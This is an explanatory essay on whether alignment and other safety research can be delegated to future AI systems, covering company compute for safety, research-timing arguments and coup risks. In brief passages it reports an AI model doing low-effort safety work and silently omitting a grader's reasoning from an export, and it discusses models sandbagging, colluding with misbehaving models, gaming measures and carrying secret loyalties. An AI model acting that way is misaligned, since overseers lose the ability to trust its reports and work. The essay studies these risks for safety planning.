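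That middle period is also when one field is most likely to be automated much faster than the other. Earlier, people do too much of the work for either field to get far ahead, and later, AI could probably automate any research its users choose. Companies might therefore face the highest safety tax when AI is least helpful in making systems safe, unless they plan for this or AI helps them agree to share the burden. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this account. One reader doubted that superintelligent systems would be good at philosophical questions without special effort. If they aren't, the tax might stay high for longer.

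### Why racing companies might not pay

Michael Dickens, in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025), doubts that companies would use their AI this way, since they already assign most of their human researchers to capabilities. They usually justify this by citing competition. When one company builds human-level AI, the next will be at most a few months behind, so the leader will have the same reason to keep its AI researchers on capabilities. It could keep giving that reason until its systems were powerful enough to kill everyone.

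Dickens sees little reason to expect AI companies to push ahead first and switch to safety at the critical time, though a perfectly altruistic company might do so. Companies might argue that today's models are far from dangerous and that they will change their priorities when the danger is close, but Dickens would find this easier to believe if they were more careful now.

Greenblatt replied that the plan may not need companies to change their priorities. If a company gives 5% of its resources to alignment now and keeps doing so, its alignment researchers will become more capable as the problem becomes harder. This argument counters the claim that companies must put *most* of their AI labour into alignment. But it holds only if 5% is enough to begin with and if AI helps alignment about as much as it helps capabilities, and the second condition conflicts with Wehner's forecast.

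Greenblatt gave two reasons to think that AI labour might help alignment more than capabilities. Someone might find an alignment method that keeps working as systems become more capable, which would more or less finish the job, whereas capabilities researchers can always look for a better algorithm. Safety research also seems to be limited more by labour than by computing power, since researchers could do much of it as pure theory. Capabilities research depends more on experiments, and Epoch AI finds that frontier companies have to spend heavily on them to learn which ideas work.

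The contrast is weaker than it looks because safety research by AI systems also needs computing power. Some alignment work requires frontier models and a lot of computing power, as OpenAI pointed out when it announced a $7.5 million grant for independent alignment research. The AI researchers themselves also run on computers, so a company that wants a thousand more of them has to find processors for them, even if they only do theory. It could use those processors for capabilities experiments or paying customers instead.

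In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking computing power from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays any benefits of finishing development. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of capabilities research unchanged. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51%. Where the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, this does almost as well as the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

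Nobody knows how well safety research works, so these percentages depend on assumptions about it. If they are roughly right, a company could do much more safety research without falling behind in the race that Dickens describes. It would lose revenue instead, and investors might object to that too.

Companies also do some alignment research because misaligned products sell badly, as DiGiovanni's argument assumes. But this incentive applies only to failures that customers notice. For example, GPT-6 Astra's low-effort work on safety research probably didn't reduce OpenAI's sales much.

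### What companies give to safety

The largest public promise of resources for automated alignment was OpenAI's pledge to give its Superalignment team a 20% share of computing power over four years. According to Fortune (2024), the team never got anything close to that. Nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The company also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra processors.

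More recently, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in the week of 13–20 July 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven work on any subject used about 12%. The 6% is close to the constant 5% in Greenblatt's example, but it comes from a single week at one company that chose its own definition of safety work. The total also excludes the computing power Anthropic uses to serve customers.

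The share of *AI labour* that goes to safety matters most here, and neither figure measures it. Both 6% and 12% would be consistent with AI systems doing most of Anthropic's safety research or hardly any of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they allocate computing power. If companies also broke down the AI's work by subject, outsiders could see how much of it went to safety research.

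Publications are a poor substitute for data on how researchers spend their time. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of companies' research, and notes that the companies publish in different ways. Google DeepMind's figure comes from an index of papers, while the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from what they feature on their websites, so the results may reflect what the companies publicize more than how their researchers spend their time.

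Anthropic has recently moved technical staff to safety work. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards when it announced in November that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders. Many of the first group came from teams that train models, so their transfer took labour directly from capabilities research. These moves are some evidence against Dickens's prediction, though security work, such as protecting a model from theft, is not alignment research.

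Anthropic's binding commitments, however, have weakened. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin's objection that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped Anthropic's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Calvin also points out that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Without a binding commitment, a company can increase its safety effort and still reverse that decision when a competitor catches up.

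### Research that can't be hurried

A company that wants to use AI for alignment may still fail for practical reasons. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback, so developers may lack the data to train AI systems to do it well. Developers also have to build tools for alignment research and fix their faults, and they may not make the effort. Even a successful automated researcher needs processors, staff to supervise it, and managers' attention. Carlsmith considers these problems extremely serious and offers no clever solution beyond putting in the work and making the time.

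Carlsmith also worries that the plan might make people complacent about how much work humans still have to do, or give companies an excuse to build dangerous systems.

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes accepts that some safety research has to wait until powerful AI exists, because nobody can check a program for errors before it exists. But he rejects the conclusion that developers should hurry to that stage. He compares this to having every alignment researcher hibernate for several years and then resume work, when they would do better to work during those years and continue afterwards.

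Byrnes also rejects moving resources from present to later research just because later researchers will know more. They will have less time, since someone less careful may be about to build the same system. Some work, probably including conceptual research, takes years however many people do it, and even a correct new idea may take years to win general acceptance. Later researchers may also discover that the whole approach to building AI was wrong when there is no time to start again. Early research can steer developers towards a safer design before they commit to another.

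Automation weakens part of this argument. Byrnes was thinking mainly of human researchers, whom companies have to find and train, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI researcher as its processors allow. AI systems also think faster, which shortens work that has to happen in sequence. But faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month, and people still need time to understand a surprising result and agree on what to do about it.

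A commenter on Byrnes's post gave a better reason for wanting the final stage to come sooner. If only three companies have the best models and one of them cares mostly about safety, about a third of automated research might go to safety. If five more companies catch up and none of the five cares much about safety, the share falls to about an eighth. This is a good argument if early AI systems can do useful alignment research, but the shares would be that high only if the safety-focused company devoted all its AI labour to safety. Anthropic, the company the commenter had in mind, used 6% of its research computing power for safety in the week it measured.

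### Buying time

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety could keep up. Fortune (2026) reported that over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, had signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if that became necessary.

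Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, which gave it at least six more weeks for safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This wait gives people time to test the model, but it doesn't give safety research a head start. Wehner had suggested a related measure that would, in which a company uses each new model only for safety research for a month before letting it work on capabilities.

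Six weeks is a long delay when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. The same delay could be much more valuable later. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, six weeks would allow 60 weeks of progress at today's pace. Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. But Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wants regulators to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would also apply to competitors, so a careful company would lose less by waiting.

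Companies would need to know that their rivals were really slowing down. Romeo Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what they use their processors for and let auditors check the records. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while customers get 51%. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That is accurate enough to detect such a large cut, but it might not be enough to verify a promise to devote 5% of computing power to safety.

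Some critics doubt that extra time would help much. They compare alignment to aviation safety, where engineers learn from the faults of real aircraft instead of from a grand theory, and they argue that researchers who stop building new systems would soon run out of things to learn. This is a reason to prefer slowing down to stopping, because more time between models lets people and AI systems find more of the faults in each one before it helps build the next.

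Human research is worth more if companies don't use AI for safety in time. In the earlier model, people have a 20% chance of solving a problem worth V, and their work is worth about 0.07V when each premise about AI has a 90% chance of holding. If the chance that companies use AI for safety in time is only 50%, human work is worth 0.13V, almost twice as much. The increase is smaller if the companies that neglect AI safety research would also ignore human findings. It is more likely to hold if the companies are willing but short of time, because they can apply a finished human solution at once.

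Work that provides more time also becomes more valuable, since both people and AI systems then have longer to succeed. If a delay raised the chance that AI systems are used in time from 50% to 60%, and people's own chance of solving the problem from 20% to 25%, the delay would be worth about 0.09V, or roughly two thirds as much as all the human research on that problem.

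## What human research done now adds to later AI research

Even if AI systems turn out to be safe, competent and reliable, and companies put them to work on safety in time, research that people do now could still matter a great deal if it makes the later AI research better. Anyone who accepts the substitution premise has to deny this. The usual reason is that AI systems may do a hundred times as much research as people, so the human part looks too small to matter.

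### Whether human and AI research add up or multiply

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) calls this view the additive model. It assumes that solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research and that it doesn't matter who does which part. In the multiplicative model, people direct AI systems and judge their results, much as a professor supervises graduate students. The better people understand a problem, the more they get out of every AI system working on it.

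Let H be the amount of human research and A the amount of AI research:

additive: output = H + A

multiplicative: output = H × A

Suppose people do 10 units of research and AI systems later do 1,000. If the two are added, an eleventh unit of human research raises the total from 1,010 to 1,011, or about 0.1%. If they are multiplied, it raises the total from 10,000 to 11,000, or 10%, which is about a hundred times the percentage gain.

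The plain product probably gives people too much credit, since it implies that doubling both kinds of research would quadruple the output. The square root of the product avoids this. Output then rises from 100 to about 104.9, or roughly 5%. A more general formula allows people to count for less than AI systems:

output = H^α × A^(1 − α)

With α = 0.5, this is the square root. With α = 0.1, the extra unit of human research adds just under 1%, still almost ten times the additive figure.

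Here H stands for what people understand once AI systems are doing the research, so research done now raises H only if its lessons still apply then. If half of those lessons are out of date by that time, the plain product rises by 5% instead of 10%. Gietelink Oldenziel is more optimistic and suggests that the research experience people gain today could be worth ten times as much at crunch time.

One commenter on the post said they could get useful answers from language models only on subjects they almost understood already, because they could then recognise a correct answer among the convincing wrong ones that tended to come first. The commenter also suggested that some people's competence might be negative in the product, so they would do worse with AI than without it. Wentworth's client, who can't tell good work from bad, might be one of them.

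The most direct experiment gives each model some support. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested did no better when they started from a human idea, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The additive model predicts this result, because one more idea adds little when the agents will try about 150 methods anyway. But the agents would have had no target without the benchmarks, which people had built. The experiment suggests that human ideas for fixing failures are replaceable when people can already measure those failures, but it gives no reason to think that human work on the measurements is replaceable too.

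### How long people remain the bottleneck

A commenter replied to Gietelink Oldenziel that a shortage of good supervisors won't hold research back for long. Someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem at crunch time could study it now to prepare to supervise the work. Or they could work on scalable oversight and related methods, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, so that people can safely use more powerful systems. The commenter expected the oversight work to help more, even with that one problem, and it would help with everyone else's problems too.

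Suppose 1,000 units of AI research are available, and each unit of human understanding is enough to direct 50 of them. With 10 units of understanding, people can direct 500 units of research, and the rest is wasted. An eleventh unit of understanding raises the useful amount to 550, a gain of 10%, as in the multiplicative model. Now suppose better oversight makes each unit of understanding enough to direct 200 units of research. With 10 units, people could then direct 2,000, twice what is available, so an eleventh would add nothing. More human understanding may therefore multiply useful AI research only until people can direct all the research available.

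Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that anyone could tell how much new oversight methods had increased the power of the systems that are safe to use. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.0001% to 99%, and narrowing that range would take the fundamental research that the commenter wanted to put second. The commenter answered that a company only needs to compare two plans for using a particular model, and can ask its safety team whether both are equally worrying.

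That comparison is easier, and companies probably can't avoid making it. But a team may be equally worried about two plans only because it has overlooked a danger in one of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes several ways this could happen.

Even if the commenter is right, the reply gives little support to the substitution premise. Scalable oversight is also research that people have to do before they can rely on AI systems, so human work on oversight would become more valuable and human work on the particular problem less valuable.

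### Reasons to start before AI can help

In a comment on Leike's 2022 plan for a minimal viable product, Paul Christiano wrote that weak AI systems that help with alignment were a significant part of his optimism and a major reason why his own research might not matter in the long run. He still gave several reasons for people to do alignment research in advance.

One benefit of doing the research now is that people learn how to automate it. Researchers who are good at alignment know better what to look for in an AI system's work, and can train the system to produce more of it. Christiano thought this was probably the best argument for doing alignment research directly. But if the aim is automation, researchers should also spend a good part of their time on automating the research, which Christiano considered about as important as doing it themselves.

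Human research done now also helps because some steps have to happen in order. If nobody has done the groundwork, people may be unable to expand alignment research quickly when AI labour becomes cheap. A company with 10,000 AI researchers and one vague question can't give each of them a useful task. Someone has to divide up the question first, which may take several attempts.

Early research could also reveal that alignment is impossible, or at least much harder than people hope. If people learn this early, they can avoid building the dangerous kinds of AI, or start on desperate alternatives while there is time. An AI system might make the same discovery in 2028, faster and with a better proof, but by then companies might already have built the systems they should have avoided. Of the reasons to do human research now, this is perhaps the one that delegation weakens least. However, the warning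 has to be convincing, and a few more years without a solution would persuade hardly anyone that none exists.

Christiano still worried that AI systems might become dangerous before they became good at alignment, or might stay poor at some parts of it. In either case, the capability or safety premise would fail, and that alone would make human research matter.

Christiano's main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely, according to the introduction to his three lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, and thinks companies should probably slow down now. One person's choice of work is weak evidence that human theoretical research is still worth doing, but it shows that someone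 can expect automation very soon and still think so.

### Unfinished agendas as instructions

Research may be useful to later AI systems even if people are decades from finishing it. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that an incomplete research agenda can still guide what AI systems work on. People can direct these systems better if they already understand the subject well. Partial progress in the last years or months before AI takes over the research could therefore be important.

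Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them) and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose). Neither is likely to produce a practical method soon. Interpretability and AI control more plausibly have short-term uses, so the case for working on them depends less on this argument.

A commenter compared alignment research with research on ageing. Much ageing research records slow changes in the same people over many years, and AI systems will get further if they inherit those records. Human research on ageing therefore still matters, although some people say it doesn't because AI will solve ageing. The comparison fits only alignment research that would be hard to recreate later, such as a record of how people used AI models in 2026. It doesn't fit a half-finished proof, which an AI system could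 reconstruct in an afternoon.

Another commenter accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still make long-term theory about ten times less useful. The time spent on it could also go to work on present models or policy. The same commenter suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have invested in a theory would like to hear that it still matters. This possible bias is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

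The commenter's most serious objection was that the agenda might misdirect research and entrench bad ideas. Suppose an agenda doubles the AI systems' rate of progress if it is right and halves it if it is wrong. It then helps on average only if its chance of being right is above one in three. At 30%, the expected rate is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.95 times the rate without the agenda. A company could limit the damage by giving the agenda to a tenth of its AI researchers and letting the others work without it. It would do even better with several agendas that make different assumptions.

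A research agenda also needs the support of whoever directs the work. One reader warned that AI researchers inside a company will pursue an agenda only if the company's leaders respect it or let AI systems choose. People who work on unusual theories should therefore spend time making them credible and explaining how they would reduce the danger. A second reader disagreed, arguing that outside researchers can direct the work themselves because companies sell models almost as good as their best ones.

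That depends on whether companies keep selling such models and whether outsiders can afford enough computing power. The first reader expected companies to keep most computing power for their own research once AI could automate research. Another reader pointed out that if progress speeds up, a company 90 days behind the leader could have a model as far behind the leader's as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. Outsiders' access to the leader's models would then matter much more. In August 2026, Anthropic was already keeping one model for internal use only. An outsider's research agenda is therefore a safer choice if it also makes sense to somebody inside a company.

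The experiment by Chen and colleagues is some evidence against the idea that AI systems need research directions from humans, but all their agents had a score to improve. An agent can use a score to check whether it is making progress, even if its first idea was poor. Agent foundations has no comparable score, and nobody has tested whether human agendas help there.

### What gains most from being early

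There are also general reasons to do some work later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) sorted the reasons for working earlier and for working later, before anyone could hand research to AI agents.

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less people know about its form and what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one part of AI safety may discover that another part mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. For these reasons, specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. An AI system that can do the research would be close to the best tool later researchers could have.

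Four considerations favour early work. The first is course setting, which means changing direction and does more good the sooner it happens. The second is self-improvement, which means gaining lasting skills or making an organisation work better. The third is growth, which means using labour now to get more labour later, for instance by recruiting people. The fourth is serial depth, which is the number of stages that must be done one after another.

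Christiano's early warning counts as course setting, and learning how to automate research counts as self-improvement. Nesov's agendas also set a course, but because they are specific research, they suffer from nearsightedness, which is another name for the objection about wrong directions. An agenda is safer if it explains how to recognise a mistake in it.

Ord thought that an hour spent growing the field or improving its direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value as an ordinary hour of labour. But he wrote when most of the danger from AI seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. A survey of experts at the time gave a median date of 2040 for AI that roughly matched people, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. If AI starts automating research within two years, some of these considerations become much weaker.

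Growing the field of human researchers loses the most value if AI systems will soon do the research. If a field grows by 20% a year, adding one researcher today leads to about 95 more after 25 years, but only 1.4 more after two. Companies will also be able to expand faster by running more copies of an AI researcher. They can't copy people who can judge the copies' work, so recruiting such people keeps more of its value than recruiting people to run experiments.

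Self-improvement loses less of its value if the multiplicative model is even roughly right. A researcher who spends this year learning to judge AI research has fewer years left to use the skill, but may direct far more work in each of them. Ord was least sure about serial depth. His examples from business suggested that work needs to start at most a couple of years ahead, which could now be all the time left.

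Ord allowed for some specific research early, mainly for its indirect benefits, such as finding out whether a danger is real or persuading other scientists to take it seriously. A reader added that concrete research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk about it. In January 2026 the forum that hosts the essay asked readers whether, over the previous decade, more should have gone into growing the community and less into research. One reader who thought so wrote that the community was still short of the talent and power needed for big problems.

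### Work to do now and work to leave

Erik Jenner, an alignment researcher, asked the same question about his own work on interpretability and on detecting when a model reaches an answer by an unusual internal route. Future AI systems could probably automate much of this work, and people might not need it to use the first of those systems safely. If both are true, it makes sense to wait until AI can do the work much faster. But if people need the research before they can safely use the first AI researchers, they can't leave it to those systems, however easy it would be to automate.

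That leaves two kinds of technical work for people to do now. One is making early AI systems safe to use as researchers, with methods that are not too speculative. Jenner's example is control evaluations, which test whether a company's safeguards would stop a model that was trying to get around them. The other is work that people will need in order to align later AI systems but that early ones won't speed up much. Ideally, such work is hard to automate but lets AI systems do a lot of further research once it is finished.

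For instance, AI systems may be poor at deciding what should count as a good explanation of a model's behaviour. But once people have a precise definition, AI systems can search for explanations that meet it. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post similarly recommended working on problems where progress is difficult to speed up now but could become easy to speed up after a few years of hard work. The commenter's example was the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads.

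Jenner cautioned that definitions are hard to work out without any experiments, so people may need to do some work that AI could later do better. They would, however, choose different experiments if the aim was to support the theory. He also didn't much trust his own forecasts of what AI would automate first. He therefore suggested shifting the mix of research somewhat rather than abandoning everything that looked easy to automate.

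David Africa, who also graded the AI-written paper on personas, is more confident. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides research into four categories, for which Africa made forecasts in March.

| Type of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
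| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | AI likely to keep improving |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI's help, with no larger change within 18 months |
| Judging what matters | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

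Africa thinks that a lack of precise questions holds back most of his team's research agendas, and this is explicit in three of the five. AI can suggest twenty ways to define a problem, but somebody still has to recognise which of them captures the original worry.

AI changes which research skills are scarce. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four to make the question precise and six to carry out the work. If AI does the six weeks' work almost instantly and makes the rest twice as fast, the project takes two weeks. A brilliant programmer who could once have saved three of the ten weeks now saves almost nothing, while someone who can find the right question in half the usual time saves one of the remaining two weeks.

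Africa concludes that funders should stop paying for people whose main skill is carrying out specified tasks, and instead fund open-ended technical work, work that makes questions precise, and tools that help senior researchers direct AI systems. He would also hire many people with good research judgement, though he is less sure about this. But people often acquire that judgement by running experiments and finding out that they were wrong. If nobody pays junior researchers to do this, there may soon be fewer people with good judgement to hire.

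By December, the evidence on these forecasts was mixed. In the trial that Africa helped to grade, the agents fell short in judgement rather than engineering, much as he had predicted. But he had also expected AI to automate well-defined mathematics 6 to 12 months after experimental machine learning. In November, the introduction to Christiano's lectures described maths as already automated, with AI research still to come. The order he predicted proved wrong within eight months, which supports Jenner's caution about forecasts. The error is weaker evidence about the forecast for making questions precise, because a definition of deception can't be checked the way a proof can.

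Cotton-Barratt reaches similar priorities by asking what companies will automate anyway. They will automate most of the skills that alignment experiments need, so safety researchers don't have to speed this up. Researchers should instead work on what those experiments would otherwise lack, above all better measures of what people want from a model.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks it is probably good to speed up the automation of conceptual research, although this could contribute to some dangerous technologies. People could collect examples of good conceptual reasoning for training, design benchmarks for such reasoning, or build software that gets more out of existing models. A good idea for a benchmark might help even before anyone builds it. If AI systems became very good at conceptual alignment research, the problem would be nearly solved, because they could work out how to automate the rest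 and how far to trust the results. Until then, experiments and direct alignment work mainly have to keep AI systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe.

Human conceptual research would then lose value too. Carlsmith's plan to use automated experiments to find better ways of judging conceptual work could have the same effect. The advice to concentrate on concepts and measures therefore applies to the next few years, and its value depends on how long AI systems remain worse at this work than at experiments.

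### Preparing for each new model

Some preparation is worth doing even if it will soon be obsolete. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to supersede almost all the preparation that people do now. He still wants people to do it, so that each AI system, as soon as it is ready, can start improving the safety of the next one.

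Suppose a company replaces its best model every four months and needs six weeks to set each one up for safety research. The company loses about a third of the time that each model is its best. If people have built the tools in advance, the company loses almost none. The tools will have saved that time even if they are useless two years later.

Hobbhahn distinguishes automating a pipeline, in which AI repeats a procedure that people designed, from automating research, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. He thought models were already good enough in 2025 for many pipelines, such as generating safety tests or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. In one example, people prepare to use a new model to monitor other AI systems. Before its release, they set up monitoring procedures and write tests for whether the new model would cooperate with a misbehaving model or deliberately underperform.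 Once it is released, they run the tests and, if it passes, use it in those procedures.

For automated research, he recommends preparing good measures of progress and a long list of well-defined projects. With thousands of AI proposals, people will have little time to understand each one, and some systems may be trying to exploit the measures. In fields where agents can do many projects at once, researchers might do more good by writing proposals than by carrying them out. Writing proposals helps less where each project depends on the result of the last.

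AI systems could write the plans for some preparations in minutes without making them happen much sooner. Protecting computers from physical theft can take months or years, and so can changing a company's habits from those of a start-up to something closer to those of an army. Getting managers to set aside computing power also takes time, particularly when everyone else in the company wants it.

Hobbhahn also asks which safety method would reliably improve if someone spent a billion dollars on computing power for it. To look for one, a new organisation might spend about $6,000 running a method, then rerun it with double the spending each time, up to $200,000. If safety improved predictably with each doubling, funders would have a reason to pay for much larger runs, and if it didn't, the test would have cost them fairly little.

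One reader feared that if people succeed in automating experiments without working out the theory, they may help start rapid AI self-improvement before there is an alignment method likely to work on a superintelligence. This objection applies more strongly to building general-purpose AI researchers than to building a better monitor, which makes present systems safer and adds little to their ability to do research.

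### A measure of honesty or 200 experiments

Suppose a safety researcher has a year to work on making models more honest. The researcher could test 200 training methods against an existing honesty benchmark or build a better benchmark.

AI systems already do work like the 200 tests. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, five agents tried roughly 150 methods for each type of failure in up to 48 hours. At that rate, they would try 200 in about 64 hours, for around $1,300 in model fees plus the cost of the processors. If a company is going to run such a search anyway, the researcher's year of tests saves it less than three days.

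A better measure is harder to replace, because someone must decide what honesty includes. Chen and colleagues define deception as saying something under pressure that the model privately knows to be false. That definition is sensible for a benchmark but doesn't cover everything people want. When GPT-6 Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of a data export and decided not to mention it, it may not have stated anything false. A measure that counted only false statements would have missed this omission. A model could also score well on such a measure by avoiding definite answers, so agents searching for a high score might find a method that makes models evasive.

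A rough calculation shows what each choice is worth. Suppose agents will later try 1,000 methods and keep the one with the highest score. The methods' real effects on honesty vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the real effects. If both follow a bell curve, the expected real effect of the chosen method, compared with the average method, is:

correlation × 5 × (expected highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve)

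For 1,000 methods, the last term is about 3.24, which gives 8.1 points.

| | Methods tried | Correlation with real honesty | Expected real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI search alone | 1,000 | 0.5 | 8.1 points |
| With 200 more experiments | 1,200 | 0.5 | 8.2 points |
| With ten times as many experiments | 10,000 | 0.5 | 9.6 points |
| With a better measure | 1,000 | 0.7 | 11.3 points |

The researcher's 200 experiments add about 0.1 points, while the better measure adds 3.2. To get the same gain with the old measure, the agents would have to try about 200,000 methods. The formula multiplies whatever the search achieves by the measure's quality.

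The researcher may fail to build a better measure. But even with a one in four chance of success, the expected gain is 0.8 points, about six times that of the experiments. The two choices would be equally good only if the chance of success fell to about 4%. AI systems might also have improved the measure later without help. If there was a 60% chance of that, the expected gain would drop to about 0.3 points, which is still more than the gain from the experiments, most of which the agents would have duplicated within days.

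The calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same however hard the agents search, but it could fall if they learn to exploit the measure's flaws. Cotton-Barratt also warns that people may become better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. Training a model to maximize its score could then produce a worse model than the most sensible training process would. The researcher can reduce this danger by hiding part of the new measure from the agents and using that part to choose among their highest-scoring methods, as Chen and colleagues did with one benchmark for each failure.

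The researcher would still need to run some experiments. Testing perhaps 20 of the 200 methods and reading what the trained models wrote could show where the old score rewards evasion or misses an omission. The agents can test the other 180 later.

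## Delegating research on problems other than takeover

A better measure of honesty would help people align AI, but some serious problems would remain even if alignment succeeded. AI systems that faithfully serve rival countries could still fight each other. People could mistreat digital minds, which are AI systems or simulated people whose welfare may matter morally. An aligned AI system might also help its owner seize power. The argument for leaving research to AI was first made about one of these problems, s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), and in some ways it applies better to these problems than to alignment.

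### The case for waiting

The argument for leaving s-risk research to aligned AI also applies to every other problem that would remain after alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse criticise this broader argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but think it is often right. For example, if AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until then.

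An aligned superintelligence would be capable, safe and probably reliable, so unlike the AI systems that would do alignment research, it would satisfy three of the argument's five premises almost automatically. For the problems that remain after alignment, the argument therefore depends mostly on whether people will use AI to work on them in time and whether work done now would change the result.

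The treatment of digital minds looks especially suitable for delay. OscarD (2026), in *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, notes that progress may require a breakthrough in the philosophy of mind, which is famously difficult. Few digital minds, if any, exist today compared with the number that may exist later. Once AI is aligned, it could do the equivalent of millions of years of human research on the subject within a few months or years, and there would be more kinds of AI to interview and test.

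*Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 memo from the research group Forethought, applies similar reasoning to AI strategy research. It recommends concentrating on decisions people will face before their capacity for such research grows a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, and deferring questions about later periods unless there is a good reason to answer them now. The subjects it would defer by default include AI welfare, space governance and the alignment of superintelligence, so it discounts alignment research too, as DiGiovanni's demand for consistency requires.

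### Problems that arrive before the help

A person may not need superintelligence to seize control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI systems that are loyal only to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people's exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. For example, a head of state might put loyal AI systems into the army. If the coup succeeded, its leaders would control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

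MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, since a takeover would be easier for AI systems with help from people who already had power. The Forethought memo also supports work on nearer-term coups, but says there is little reason to work directly on coups that only much stronger AI would make possible.

Sometimes people can postpone the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now. People could then consult superintelligence about how to share out other stars before anyone had claimed them.

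### Opportunities that close

Other problems require early action even though they arrive late. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect whether they later build armies of drones. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the previous significant agreement had stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Early legislation may set a similar precedent for digital minds. The 2026 essay *Open strategic questions for digital minds* describes recent bills in US states that would ban legal personhood for AI and declare AI systems non-conscious.

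Even very fast research can't shorten every delay. Political leaders usually hold office for years, and companies can take months or longer to replace a chief executive. If an irresponsible leader is in office when superintelligence arrives, even an excellent AI-written paper on good leadership will come too late. Leaders may also need years to learn enough to understand the advice they get.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of reaching superintelligence first, and the winner can take everything. They could agree in advance that the winner will keep 80% of the world's resources and leave the loser 20%. Suppose also that each country values a share *s* at √*s*, so that going from nothing to 20% matters more than going from 80% to 100%. The expected values are:

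without the deal: 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5

with the deal: 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

Both countries should sign. Once one of them has won, however, it has no selfish reason to share, because keeping everything is worth 1 to it and keeping 80% is worth about 0.89. A superintelligence might draft a better treaty, but by then the winner would no longer want one. The countries would also have to make their promises credible beforehand, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider very challenging.

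### Changing the help that AI gives

Early work can also change when AI help arrives, what kind of help it is, and who gets it. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive parts of the US and British governments could not easily use the best AI models. Changing the rules for buying and using them could give officials good advice months earlier, which might matter a great deal if events were moving fast. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes benchmarks for AI systems that do "macrostrategy", research on the largest questions about how the future should go.

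Two equally capable AI advisers could give very different advice. If a politician asked how to stay in office, one might help rig the rules, while the other might offer only advice that would benefit the public. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the documents in which companies specify how their models should behave could set standards that carry over to superintelligent advisers.

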